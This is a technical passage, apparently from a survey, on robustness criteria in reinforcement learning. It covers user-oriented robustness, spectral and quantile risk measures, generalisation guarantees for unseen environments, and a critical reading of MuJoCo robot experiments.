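Haoyi You and colleagues also have an algorithm for a user who has no estimate of D and can only run the policy in whatever environments turn up. It groups consecutive episodes into n clusters, averages the returns within each cluster, and sorts the clusters by their averages. Each cluster covers an interval of length 1/n in this order, and its weight is the area under W over that interval.

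The guarantee is again a score within ε of the best, now with a chosen probability, and it requires on the order of 1/ε^(2d+4) episodes per iteration. With two parameters, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 256, whereas it multiplies the number of blocks by 4 when the distribution is known. The appendix derives this total from about 1/ε² episodes per cluster and 1/ε^(2d+2) clusters. The theorem in the main text mistakenly swaps these two numbers, which doesn't change their product.

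The clusters work only if the environment drifts slowly. The proof assumes that consecutive episodes have nearly the same p, so that a cluster's average approximates the return in one environment. It also assumes that the drift eventually visits environments in the proportions given by D. Road temperature over a few months might meet both assumptions.

Drawing the episodes in each cluster independently could hide a policy's poor performance in some environments. If the algorithm forms clusters of 100 independent episodes with policy B, each cluster contains about ten bad episodes, and each average lies close to 92. Even at k = 21, B would then score about 87 instead of 27.9 and rank above A. A designer who can tell which episodes share an environment should group them by environment.

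### The metric as a limited adversary

The metric is itself a max-min criterion, but over a different set. With n equally likely environments, W assigns n weights to the positions in the order, from the largest to the smallest. A hypothetical adversary knows the policy's returns and can assign these weights to the environments in any order, trying to make the weighted average low.

If a better environment has a larger weight than a worse one, swapping their weights lowers the average by the difference in weights times the difference in returns. The adversary can repeat such swaps until the largest weight is on the lowest return, the next largest on the next lowest, and so on. User-oriented robustness uses this order, so ℰ(π) is the minimum over all orders, a fact known as the rearrangement inequality. Mixing several orders doesn't help the adversary, because a mixture of averages can't be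 lower than the lowest of them.

Each set of weights adds up to 1, so it is also a probability distribution over environments. Writing 𝒬 for the set of all orders and mixtures,

ℰ(π) = min over q in 𝒬 of [ Σ q(p) J(π, p) ]

*SOREL* uses this minimax form to train models, and *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (2012) proves the counterpart for continuous distributions. The set 𝒬 depends on D and W but not on the policy. It consists of the distributions that give every group of environments with total probability x under D a probability no greater than the area under W from 0 to x. For the one-number family this limit is 1 − (1 − x)^(k+1), so the adversary can raise a group's probability from 10 per cent to 19 per cent at k = 1, and to about 90 per cent at k = 21.

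So k also protects against an incorrect D. If the real frequencies differ from D but stay within 𝒬, the policy's average return in deployment is at least ℰ(π). At k = 1, for example, policy B's average return is at least 84.8 as long as its bad environment makes up no more than 19 per cent of cases. A user who distrusts the estimate of D therefore has a reason to choose k above 0, even with no special concern for bad environments.

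The worst-α average, or CVaR, has W equal to 1/α for ranks up to α and 0 above. This corresponds to the simplest limit on the adversary, which may choose any distribution that raises no environment's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to train policies on synthetic runs that a generative model steers towards low returns. In the ten-environment example, B's worst-α average is 100 − 8/α for α of at least 0.1. It equals 60 at α = 0.2, so a user who looks at the worst fifth is indifferent between the two policies.

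Computing a worst-α average takes care when there are few environments. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, warns that the common definition, the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, is wrong for discrete cases. At α = 0.15, B's quantile is 100, so the common definition averages every return and gives 92. The correct calculation counts the bad environment fully and one good environment at half weight, which gives about 46.7.

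### Spectral and distortion risk measures

In finance, the same formula is applied to losses or profits instead of returns and is called a spectral risk measure. It is a weighted average of an outcome's quantiles that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. According to *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Acerbi introduced these measures in 2002. They belong to the larger class of distortion risk measures, which can put extra weight on any outcomes, including the best. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) traces this larger class to a 1987 paper by Yaari.

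Requiring W to be non-increasing makes the corresponding risk measure coherent. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a distortion measure is coherent if and only if its distortion function is concave, which for returns means that the weights never rise with rank. Coherence implies that a mixture of two prospects is never riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks. The swapping argument above also requires a non-increasing W, because otherwise an adversary would no longer choose the prescribed order.

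Non-increasing weights also help computationally. Chen and Bowling prove that if such weights meet a mild smoothness condition, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, at least over short horizons. Optimising a single percentile, by contrast, is NP-hard in general.

A non-increasing W cannot express a preference that many users would recognise. Someone who wants 95 per cent of environments to reach as high a return as possible cares about the return at rank 0.05 and not about the ranks below it. Cousins, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual workaround of applying max-min to a set that contains the true model with high probability. They find that such sets are often larger than necessary and make the policy too cautious.

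Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR* that every spectral measure is also a mixture of worst-α averages. For the family with robustness degree k, their conversion formula gives the level α a density of k(k + 1)α(1 − α)^(k−1). The average α in the mixture is 2/(k + 2), or about 0.67 at k = 1 and 0.09 at k = 21. You et al. use k = 21 as a stand-in for the worst tenth, but the match is only rough, since B scores 27.9 at k = 21 and 20 on its worst tenth.

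Moghimi and Ku apply the formula to the random return of single episodes in one environment. User-oriented robustness applies it to J(π, p), which is already averaged over the episodes in each environment. Suppose that in every environment, policy C earns 20 in a random one out of ten episodes and 100 in the rest. Its expected return is 92 everywhere, so it scores 92 at every k, while B scores 84.8 at k = 1. A spectral measure over episodes would give both policies the same score. If a single bad episode can destroy the robot, the metric measures the wrong kind of variation, and the user would need to apply W to episodes instead.

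### Does the metric generalise max-min?

You et al. state that user-oriented robustness includes max-min robustness as a special case, because putting all the weight on rank 0 gives the minimum of J(π, p). This is right for their problem, which has a fixed family of environments and a distribution over it, but two qualifications apply.

The limit is the minimum if we ignore sets of environments with probability zero. Petrik correctly calls it the essential infimum, and Chen and Bowling describe it as the worst case "over the support" of the distribution. If D includes no friction values below 0.5, no choice of W makes the metric depend on performance at friction 0.4, whereas a max-min designer can include that value without assigning it a probability.

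No finite k reaches the limit either. An environment with probability one in a million receives about 22 millionths of the weight at k = 21. To give it half the weight, the user would have to set k to about 693,000. For rare disasters, the metric and max-min can differ at any k a user would realistically choose.

The other qualification is that the metric excludes adversaries that act at every step, because p stays fixed for the whole episode. In the earlier slipping example, as k grows, the slide's score under user-oriented robustness approaches 0.09, its success rate on the worse of the two real floors. The robust Bellman equation gives 0.07, which no W over the two real floors produces. The metric therefore doesn't include the standard robust Markov decision process as a special case, although You and colleagues cite work on that model as an instance of what they generalise.

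A designer could avoid this by making p a list with one slipping probability per state. The limit would then be 0.07. But d would equal the number of states, and with ten values for each of a hundred states, the algorithm would need 10^100 blocks.

Queeney and Benosman take a more practical approach and apply a coherent distortion measure over possible models at every transition. They prove this is equivalent to guarding against an adversary that reweights the models separately at each state and action. This adversary is far stronger than one with a single limit for the whole episode. If it can multiply a model's probability by up to 1/α = 10 at each step, the probability of an unlucky sequence of 100 transitions could grow by a factor of up to 10^100, as long as it doesn't exceed 1. The adversary behind a worst-tenth average over environments can multiply that probability by at most 10 over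 the whole episode.

Coache and Jaimungal nonetheless argue for the step-by-step version. A plan that is best by an overall risk measure at the start may no longer be best when the robot reaches a later state. Someone who chose a careful gait because the floor might be icy may want a different one after fifty steps on dry ground. Applying the risk measure at each step keeps the choices consistent over time. However, Petrik points out that nesting risk measures approximates the overall risk poorly and is hard to interpret. The overall version seems better for a user who has to pick a number and explain it.

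### Choosing the weights

You and colleagues let the user choose W, and their motivating example is a computer game in which some players like to attack and others to defend. The preference function can't represent that difference. It depends only on returns, so two policies with the same returns in every environment get the same score however they play. A preference for attacking should be encoded in the reward. W represents only how much return the user will give up in good environments to gain some in bad ones.

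The person who chooses k may not be the one who faces the bad environments. Chen and Bowling motivate their work with medical treatment, where a policy that is best on average may still bring poor outcomes for a substantial minority of patients. In that setting, each environment is a type of patient, and k sets how much weight the patients served worst get relative to everyone else, so a hospital shouldn't leave the choice of k to whoever configures the training run.

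A practical method is to start from the weight on some fraction of cases that the user can picture. To put a share w of the weight on the worst fraction α, set

k = ln(1 − w) / ln(1 − α) − 1

Putting half the weight on the worst tenth gives k ≈ 5.6, and putting half on the worst hundredth gives k ≈ 68. Alternatively, a user can look at policy B's returns and name the constant return that would be just as acceptable. If the answer is 70, then 20 + 80 × 0.9^(k+1) = 70, so k ≈ 3.5. Repeating the question for a second policy helps check the fit. If the two answers imply very different values of k, the one-number family doesn't fit this user's preferences.

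Multiplying every return by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the order of the policies at any k. By contrast, Petrik notes that with the entropic risk measure, another common choice, the degree of caution depends on the scale of the rewards.

The value does depend on D. Suppose the example had ten more environments, with all twenty equally likely, and A and B both earned 100 in each new one. The trade-off in the original ten would not change, but the probability of B's bad environment would fall to 5 per cent, and the choice would flip at k ≈ 12.5 instead of 5.6. Adding easy cases to a test suite therefore raises the k needed to reject a policy with the same failure.

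Hopeless environments, where every policy earns the same minimum, have no such effect. They rank at the bottom for every policy, and removing those positions from W leaves the rest with the same shape and the same k. But a worst-tenth average can't distinguish between the policies once such environments make up a tenth of D.

Two preference functions can also focus on roughly the same part of the distribution and still produce different policies. Chen and Bowling compared two versions of their objective on a small model of insulin dosing, with nine states, three actions and three decisions a day. One used the worst of 5 sampled models, and the other used one chosen at random from the worst 10 of 50. Both focus on roughly the lowest fifth, but the second has a much sharper cut-off. In tests on more than 10,000 sampled models, the second version's policy did slightly better than the first's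 in the lowest 20 per cent but worse in the favourable models.

A score with a large k also takes more samples to estimate accurately. Mehta and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimate by a quantity proportional to the square of the largest weight, here k + 1, divided by the number of samples. Raising k from 1 to 21 therefore takes 121 times as many sampled environments to keep the same bound. With 100 test environments, the single worst one has about 20 per cent of the weight at k = 21, so the score can change noticeably when a new sample contains a slightly worse floor.

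## Theory: low performance in environments never seen in training

User-oriented robustness can rank an environment only after someone has run the policy in it. This matters when low returns come from a failure to generalise, because training returns are then a poor guide to returns in other environments.

Suppose a robot learns to earn the maximum return, 100, in each of 200 training mazes. The plain average, the lowest return and the user-oriented score at every k are then all 100, so training has nothing left to improve under any choice of weights. The same policy may still get lost in one new maze in twenty. Those mazes would have the lowest ranks and the largest weights, but the training data contain no such low-return mazes to reweight.

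Testing a policy reveals only the mazes where that policy fails. A designer could run the policy in thousands of new mazes, list the 5 per cent where it fails, and add them to the training set. The retrained policy will probably solve the listed mazes, but it may fail in others. If the failures of two training runs were unrelated, only 5 per cent of the mazes where the first policy fails would also defeat the second. Real failures probably overlap more, since some mazes are hard for most policies. Even so, an uncertainty set made from the list would mostly guard against the old policy's mistakes.

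### What a finite training set leaves uncertain

In an example by Ghosh and colleagues, a robotic zookeeper can find the otters by reading the zoo's map or by peeking through the windows of every enclosure. Peeking works in 95 per cent of zoos, whether or not the robot trained in them. Map reading never fails in the training zoos, so training favours it. In new zoos, map reading is better only if the robot reads more than 95 per cent of the maps correctly, and the training returns contain no information about its accuracy there.

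Many ways of reading maps fit all the training maps but give different answers for a new one. The robot is therefore uncertain where the otters are, as if part of the state were hidden, even though every map is correct. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data rather than from chance is called epistemic.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this idea as the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the policy observes only part of the state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. At the start of each episode, an environment is drawn at random from those that fit the training data, according to its probability given those data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return at test time if the designer's prior probabilities are right.

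The best policy in such a model can choose actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Going straight to the otters is faster than peeking in every zoo, but peeking can still be the best choice for a robot that doesn't know which zoo it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and that a policy that is optimal in most of the possible environments can still do very badly on average across them.

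They demonstrate the problem with a guessing task. A program sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to always give the same picture the same label, so if its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess forever. With γ = 0.99, it then loses 100 points, so a policy that misreads one new picture in ten loses 10 points on average. A policy that tries the ten possible labels in order of likelihood loses at most 9 points on a misread picture, or at most 0.9 on average. Both policies are perfect on the training pictures, so neither max-min nor user-oriented robustness can distinguish between them using those pictures alone.

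Memory helps in this task because the environment stays fixed, so a wrong guess rules out a label for the rest of the episode, whereas memory brought no benefit in a rectangular robust Markov decision process. A policy without memory should randomise, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the labels' probabilities. If a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1, the policy should guess "shirt" 75 per cent of the time. It then needs 1.6 guesses on average, while a policy that always guesses "shirt" never finishes if the picture shows a coat. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain each case is, so adding the same amount everywhere is no substitute.

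The prior is the weak point, because nobody can assign a credible probability to every way a maze might work. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it by drawing several random subsets of the training levels, training a policy on each, and penalising differences between the policies. Their objective is still an average return. A user who cares about low returns could apply W to the possible environments, but the ranks would then also depend on the prior.

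### Interpolation and extrapolation

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, separates robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method. The goal is a low error in the worst environment the system may ever meet. The method minimises the largest error over the training environments. Arjovsky argues that the method need not achieve the goal, because it amounts to minimising a weighted average of training errors. If R_e is the error in training environment e, then under standard smoothness conditions there are weights λ_e ≥ 0 such that the method's solution is a stationary point of

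Σ λ_e R_e

Small changes to the solution that minimises the largest training error leave a weighted average of the training errors the same, to first order. If a small change lowered the error in every environment tied for the largest error, it would lower the maximum, and the solution would not have been the best. Such a change is impossible only when the gradients of the tied errors cancel out under some set of non-negative weights. User-oriented robustness also produces a weighted average, with the weights set by rank.

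Arjovsky's example is a prediction task in which a program estimates a number Y from two measurements. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = βY + noise

X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and β differs between environments. A predictor that uses only X₁ has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. In the training environments β is 10 or 20, so X₂ predicts Y very accurately. Minimising the larger of the two training errors gives a predictor of about 0.20X₁ + 0.06X₂, with an error of 0.20 in both environments. The weights λ are 0.67 and 0.33. In a new environment with β = −200, where X₂ and Y are related with the opposite sign, this predictor has an error of about 330. Minimising the unweighted average of the training errors gives an error of about 280 there, so guarding against the worst training environment slightly increased the error in the new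 one.

Arjovsky calls this interpolation because every mixture of the two training environments favours X₂. To extrapolate, a method would have to detect that the relation between X₂ and Y changed between those environments, and therefore avoid relying on X₂.

If we add a third training environment with β = −10 to the example, minimising the largest error gives X₁ alone, and the error at β = −200 is 1. The plain average over the same three environments still uses X₂ and has an error of about 37 at β = −200. Max-min training can therefore help far beyond the training range if the mistake causes a large error in one of the training environments, but the zookeeper's training zoos included no such environment. The proposition is also less informative for neural networks, because one weighted average can have many stationary points with equal training returns and different returns elsewhere.

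To extrapolate reliably, a method needs assumptions about how new environments differ from the training environments. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks with a single decision, such as choosing a drug dose. It looks for inputs whose relation to the reward is the same in all training environments, and proves that the best policy based on such inputs generalises to unseen environments. The proof assumes that these relations also hold in unseen environments, and that environments change the inputs but not how the reward arises from them. It also assumes that every environment can produce every value of the observed inputs, so the policy never has to extrapolate to a new input.

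Another approach is to generate new training environments. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) train a robot to grasp objects such as mugs. A neural network compresses each mug into a short list of numbers, and another predicts from this list how badly the policy will do. The program then shifts the numbers to worsen the predicted performance, with a penalty for large shifts, and turns the result back into a mug, perhaps one with a smaller opening. Unlike reweighting, this method can guard against objects that are absent from the training data. But the worst-case bound applies to predicted performance, not actual performance, and the new mugs vary only in ways the network could learn from the old ones.

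### The arithmetic of sampled environments

If 1 per cent of environments are bad, a random sample of 100 training environments has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of including none of them. With 200, the chance is 13 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one requires about 300, and a single example may not be enough to learn from.

The same calculation applies to testing. If a policy fails in a share f of environments, it passes 300 independent tests with probability (1 − f)^300, which is 5 per cent when f ≈ 0.01. So if the policy never fails in 300 random tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 per cent of environments. With one failure in 300 tests, the limit is about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

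These limits hold only if deployment draws environments from the same distribution as the tests and the designer fixes the policy before testing. Someone who tries 20 policies on the same 300 environments and keeps one that never failed can claim only a limit of about 2 per cent. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) explains the same problem for average returns. For a fixed policy, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. That bound does not hold for a policy chosen using those samples. A bound that covers every policy in a finite list does hold for the chosen one, but it is wider. With returns between 0 and 1 and 300 samples, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.08 for one policy and 0.17 for a list of a million.

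A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so Wang and colleagues add assumptions about the smoothness of the policy and the environment. A separate test set avoids this difficulty. Wang and colleagues call the error from a finite sample intrinsic and the error from a changed distribution external. Collecting more samples reduces only the intrinsic error.

### Certificates for unseen environments

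Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend this arithmetic to cases where even the return in each test environment is uncertain. One of their examples is a drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles in varying wind. They draw 600 environments at random, train a policy on 300, and keep the other 300 for verification. In each verification environment they:

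1. record up to a million runs
2. use them to estimate a range for every transition probability
3. compute the policy's lowest possible performance within those ranges.

The guaranteed performance is the lowest of the 300 results. For the drone it is a success probability of 0.710, very close to the policy's true worst result of 0.711 in those environments. With 99 per cent confidence, the policy does worse than this in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. In tests, it did so in 0.3 per cent. The 2.7 per cent limit would fall to about 1.5 per cent if the performance in each environment were known exactly, and the difference comes from estimating it from runs.

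The designer can discard the lowest results to obtain a higher guaranteed performance. Discarding five raises the limit to 5.2 per cent, and discarding ten raises it to 7.5 per cent. Lowering k involves a similar trade-off.

The certificate works for any training method and any distribution, even an unknown one, but it requires independent draws from the distribution that the policy will meet in deployment. The method as described also assumes that all environments allow the same transitions, with different probabilities. This excludes mazes whose walls move, although Schnitzer and colleagues explain how to drop the assumption by estimating only the policy's performance. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that such guarantees have the drawback of containing one probability inside another. Even if the certificate is correct, the policy may still fall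 short in 2.7 per cent of environments, which may be unacceptable where safety is critical.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds limit the average loss of a policy drawn at random from a learned distribution over policies. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the bound weakens as this distribution moves away from one fixed before training. Such bounds are harder to calculate in reinforcement learning because successive steps in an episode depend on each other. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this dependence and obtains informative bounds for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists several uses of PAC-Bayes bounds to certify robot policies for unseen environments. Because these bounds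 apply to average loss, they do not rule out very poor performance in a few environments.

None of these certificates covers a change of distribution. A bound in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* by Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) does, if the user can limit the size of the change. Let Π be the original distribution over environments and G the new one. For losses between 0 and 1,

expected loss under G ≤ expected loss under Π + √(KL(G‖Π)/2)

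KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of G from Π. When KL is 0.02, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.1. Matymov and colleagues use the bound for supervised learning, but it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including a fixed policy's loss in each environment.

A divergence of 0.02 is small. For the bell curve of floor frictions with a standard deviation of 0.1, it corresponds to moving the mean from 0.80 to 0.78. Moving the mean to 0.70 gives a divergence of 0.5, and the bound then allows the loss to rise by 0.5, which is half its range. Neither the bound nor an uncertainty set based on this divergence helps with environments that Π rules out.

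The bound holds for rare failures but is loose. If a policy fails in 1 per cent of environments, a divergence of 0.02 can raise the failure rate to at most about 3.6 per cent, but the bound gives 11 per cent. It is almost exact for a policy that fails half the time. The bound also requires the true expected loss under Π, so a user who has only the training average has to add a margin for sampling error.

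### What is intractable

Certifying a policy can take a few hundred test environments, but finding a good one can be far harder. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) considers environments that share states, actions and transitions and differ only slightly in their rewards. One policy is optimal from the start in all of them, and an efficient algorithm can solve each environment separately. The paper proves that finding a policy with a nearly optimal average return can still require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the episode or the number of features that describe a state and action. This holds even if sampling environments isn't counted towards this number.

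The rewards in the construction differ by about 1/H per step, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so the differences can add up to the whole return. After a wrong step, each environment may still have an excellent continuation, but no single continuation is good in all of them. Solving the environments one at a time therefore doesn't easily reveal that the step was wrong.

The problem becomes easy if the environments differ by much less than 1/H. With returns between 0 and 1, identical rewards and 1,000 steps, a total variation distance of 0.0001 between transition laws changes any policy's return by at most 0.1, so a policy that is good in one environment is good in all. At a distance of 0.001, the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative. Malik and colleagues also prove that generalisation is tractable when one policy is nearly optimal from every state in every environment and the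 environments share deterministic transitions, which they describe as a toy setting. Their negative result concerns the worst case, so typical families of environments may be easier.

Finding a max-min policy for a finite list of known environments is NP-hard, and Schnitzer and colleagues cite a proof that this holds for memoryless policies even with only two environments. If unseen environments can differ from the training environments in arbitrary ways, no amount of computing can solve the max-min problem for them.

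### Quantile risk minimisation

A designer can ask for good performance in most environments and accept failure in a small share. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose this as a middle position between the average and the worst case. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution, which nobody needs to know. In terms of returns, the user picks a share q, and the score of a policy is

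the largest t such that J(π, p) ≥ t in at least a share q of environments

At q = 0.5 this is the median return, and at q = 1 it is the worst case, ignoring environments with probability zero. In the earlier example with ten environments, policy A earned 60 everywhere, and policy B earned 100 in nine and 20 in the tenth. A therefore scores 60 at every q, while B scores 100 at q = 0.9 and 20 at any higher q. If B earned minus a million in the tenth environment, it would still score 100 at q = 0.9, but its user-oriented score would fall drastically.

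To train with this criterion, Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the distribution of errors in the training environments. The curve extends beyond the largest training error, so the method allows for larger errors in testing. How far it extends depends on the smoothing rule, and we can't tell from the data which rule is right.

In the simplest version, the criterion is the mean training error plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with q. As q approaches 1, the method has to make the errors equal across environments. It can even raise the error in an easy environment to match the others, which would never lower an average with non-negative weights. Arjovsky's argument therefore need not apply to this method.

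In Arjovsky's example, requiring equal errors in two training environments does not rule out the max-min predictor, which has equal errors at β = 10 and β = 20. With a third environment at β = 30, the errors can be equal only if the predictor ignores X₂ and uses X₁ alone, which gives an error of 1 in every environment. The max-min predictor for the same three environments has a largest training error of 0.40, but its error at β = −200 is about 155.

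Equal errors are a sensible aim in this example because X₁ predicts Y equally well everywhere, an assumption Eastwood and colleagues need for their proof. A walking robot need not get the same reward on ice as on dry ground. Setting q close to 1 could make it slower on dry ground without improving its performance on ice.

The experiments use supervised learning. One task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's colour indicates the right answer 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training sets, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test set. Its shape indicates the right answer 75 per cent of the time in all three. Minimising the larger training error gave a test accuracy of 29.0 per cent, hardly better than the 27.9 per cent from minimising the average. The quantile method reached 71.4 per cent, close to the 72.1 per cent of a program trained on grey digits.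 Without a preliminary phase of ordinary training, the quantile method reached only 53.4 per cent.

In a larger task, programs learned to identify animals in photographs from 243 camera traps and were then tested on 48 new ones. The loss at the worst new trap was 5.25 after average training, 5.54 after max-min training and 3.55 after quantile training with q = 0.99, so max-min training did not protect even the worst held-out case. The quantile method also had the lowest average loss of the three. But results from only 48 test traps are weak evidence about the worst 1 per cent, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the new traps may not come from the training distribution. They also note that q matches the true share precisely only when there are many training environments, and with a handful it only sets how cautious the training is.

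### What the deployer must know

The three notions demand different knowledge from the person who deploys the policy.

| Notion | The deployer must supply | The deployer need not know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | A set containing every relevant environment, and a way to find the policy's worst one | How often each environment occurs | Deployment leaves the set, or the search misses the worst environment |
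| User-oriented | D, or environments that arrive in the proportions of D, and a preference function W | Which environments are bad for the policy | D is wrong, or the ranks come only from environments the policy has already learned |
| Quantile guarantee | Independent held-out draws from the deployment distribution, a share q and a confidence level | D itself, and which environments are bad | The distribution shifts, or the remaining environments are disastrous |

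Max-min requires no held-out tests if the set of environments is small and the designer can compute the policy's return in each one. The designer cannot do this for billions of possible mazes. Testing the policy in 300 random held-out mazes and reporting the lowest return gives a quantile guarantee, even if the report calls that return the worst case. The guarantee is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the policy earns at least that much in about 99 per cent of mazes.

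The same tests also give a lower limit for the user-oriented score. Suppose the lowest of the 300 returns is 60 and no return can be negative. At worst, the policy earns 0 in the 1 per cent of mazes that the tests may have missed. These mazes have about 2 per cent of the weight at k = 1 and 20 per cent at k = 21, so, with the same confidence, the score is at least 58.8 at k = 1 and 48.1 at k = 21. The lower limit for the max-min score is 0, because a return of 0 in a single unseen maze would make the whole score 0.

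## Experiments: simulated robots with varied physics

An experimenter can change friction, mass or density by any amount, so these parameters suit both a max-min search over a range and a ranking over a distribution. Most of the studies use the MuJoCo physics simulator and its standard robots. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat figure that runs on a front and a back leg, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid has a human shape. All five earn reward mainly by moving forward. Reacher is an arm that must bring its tip to a target.

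### Training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) in 2016. It runs the policy in randomly drawn environments, keeps the episodes with the lowest returns, and updates the policy on those alone. This amounts to maximising a worst-α average over episodes.

Suppose 2 per cent of floors are slippery and the robot always falls on them. In a batch of 100 episodes, about two come from slippery floors. If the program keeps only the worst ten episodes, those two make up a fifth of the training data instead of a fiftieth. The other eight are the unluckiest episodes on ordinary floors. The program discards the remaining ninety after simulating them.

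EPOpt ignores the episodes that went well, so nothing in its objective preserves good performance in easy environments. Jiang, Li and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with MRPO (Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization), which builds on EPOpt but improves average and worst-case performance together. You et al. considered MRPO the state of the art when they tested user-oriented robustness.

### Six tasks and three robustness degrees

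You et al. compared their method, UOR-RL, with EPOpt, MRPO and two versions of domain randomisation. All the methods updated the policy with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. In five tasks, they varied friction between 0.5 and 1.1 and body density between 750 and 1,250. In Reacher, they varied the size and length of the arm's body. They trained each method with six random seeds and tested the policies on 100 parameter settings, drawn from bell curves cut off at the ends of each range.

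They trained UOR-RL separately for k = 0 (the plain average), k = 1 and k = 21. Each of the other methods had one set of policies, which they scored for all three values of k. In each cell below, the first number is the score of UOR-RL with a known environment distribution D, and the second is the highest score among the four other methods. The ± figures are standard deviations over the six seeds.

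| Task | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 20.0 ± 1.1 / 19.3 ± 1.2 | 14.4 ± 0.9 / 12.6 ± 0.6 | 3.8 ± 0.9 / −0.1 ± 1.8 |
| Hopper | 2,007 ± 379 / 1,993 ± 159 | 1,942 ± 349 / 1,578 ± 334 | 824 ± 583 / 678 ± 641 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,910 ± 135 / 2,652 ± 125 | 3,067 ± 169 / 2,665 ± 148 | 2,497 ± 405 / 2,523 ± 196 |
| Humanoid | 104.5 ± 18.7 / 99.8 ± 6.9 | 95.6 ± 17.6 / 89.5 ± 5.7 | 35.5 ± 8.0 / 34.9 ± 5.7 |
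| Ant | 3,393 ± 241 / 2,475 ± 86 | 3,212 ± 187 / 2,307 ± 193 | 3,132 ± 119 / 2,192 ± 154 |
| Walker 2d | 1,403 ± 235 / 1,268 ± 548 | 1,373 ± 567 / 1,368 ± 519 | 624 ± 284 / 515 ± 419 |

UOR-RL has the higher mean in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is HalfCheetah at k = 21, where MRPO scores 2,523 and UOR-RL scores 2,497. But many of the spreads overlap, and the difference is more than twice its standard error in only seven comparisons, all in Reacher, HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker 2d at k = 1, UOR-RL leads by 5 points, with standard deviations above 500.

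The distribution-free version, which learns from whatever environments it encounters, did less well. You et al. write that it beats the other methods at k = 1, but on Walker 2d it scores 1,268 against 1,368 for MRPO. On Hopper at k = 21 it scores 452, behind MRPO, EPOpt and one version of domain randomisation. On Humanoid at k = 21 it scores 33 with a standard deviation of 45, so some of the six policies must have scored far higher than others.

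The MRPO score on Walker 2d is doubtful. For a fixed policy, the score at k = 1 can't exceed the plain average over the same tests (k = 0), because it moves weight from high returns to low ones. Yet MRPO scores 1,368 at k = 1 and 1,268 at k = 0, although You and colleagues used the same MRPO policies for both. Either the two scores come from different test runs or one of them is wrong. MRPO's scores on HalfCheetah and Ant have the same problem, but the discrepancy is only about 10 points.

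### Were the test environments new?

The 100 test settings were new draws, but no method had to extrapolate. According to the paper's appendix, EPOpt, MRPO and one version of domain randomisation trained on uniform draws from the same ranges as the tests, while UOR-RL and the other version trained on draws from the same bell curves as the tests.

For most tasks, UOR-RL with a known D used 100 blocks, each spanning 0.06 in friction and 50 in density, so every test environment is close to one from training. The experiment therefore measures how well the methods trade off performance between familiar environments. It can't detect failures of generalisation such as the zookeeper's misreading of new maps.

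The choice of training distribution also favoured UOR-RL over EPOpt and MRPO. About 68 per cent of the test frictions lie between 0.7 and 0.9, but only a third of uniform training draws do, so EPOpt and MRPO spent much of their training on floors that were rare in the tests.

### What the weights contributed

At k = 0, UOR-RL has the same objective as domain randomisation on the bell curves. If UOR-RL's advantage came from the weights, the two methods should score about the same at k = 0. They do on Reacher and Hopper, but UOR-RL scores 3,393 on Ant and 2,910 on HalfCheetah, against 2,475 and 2,420 for domain randomisation.

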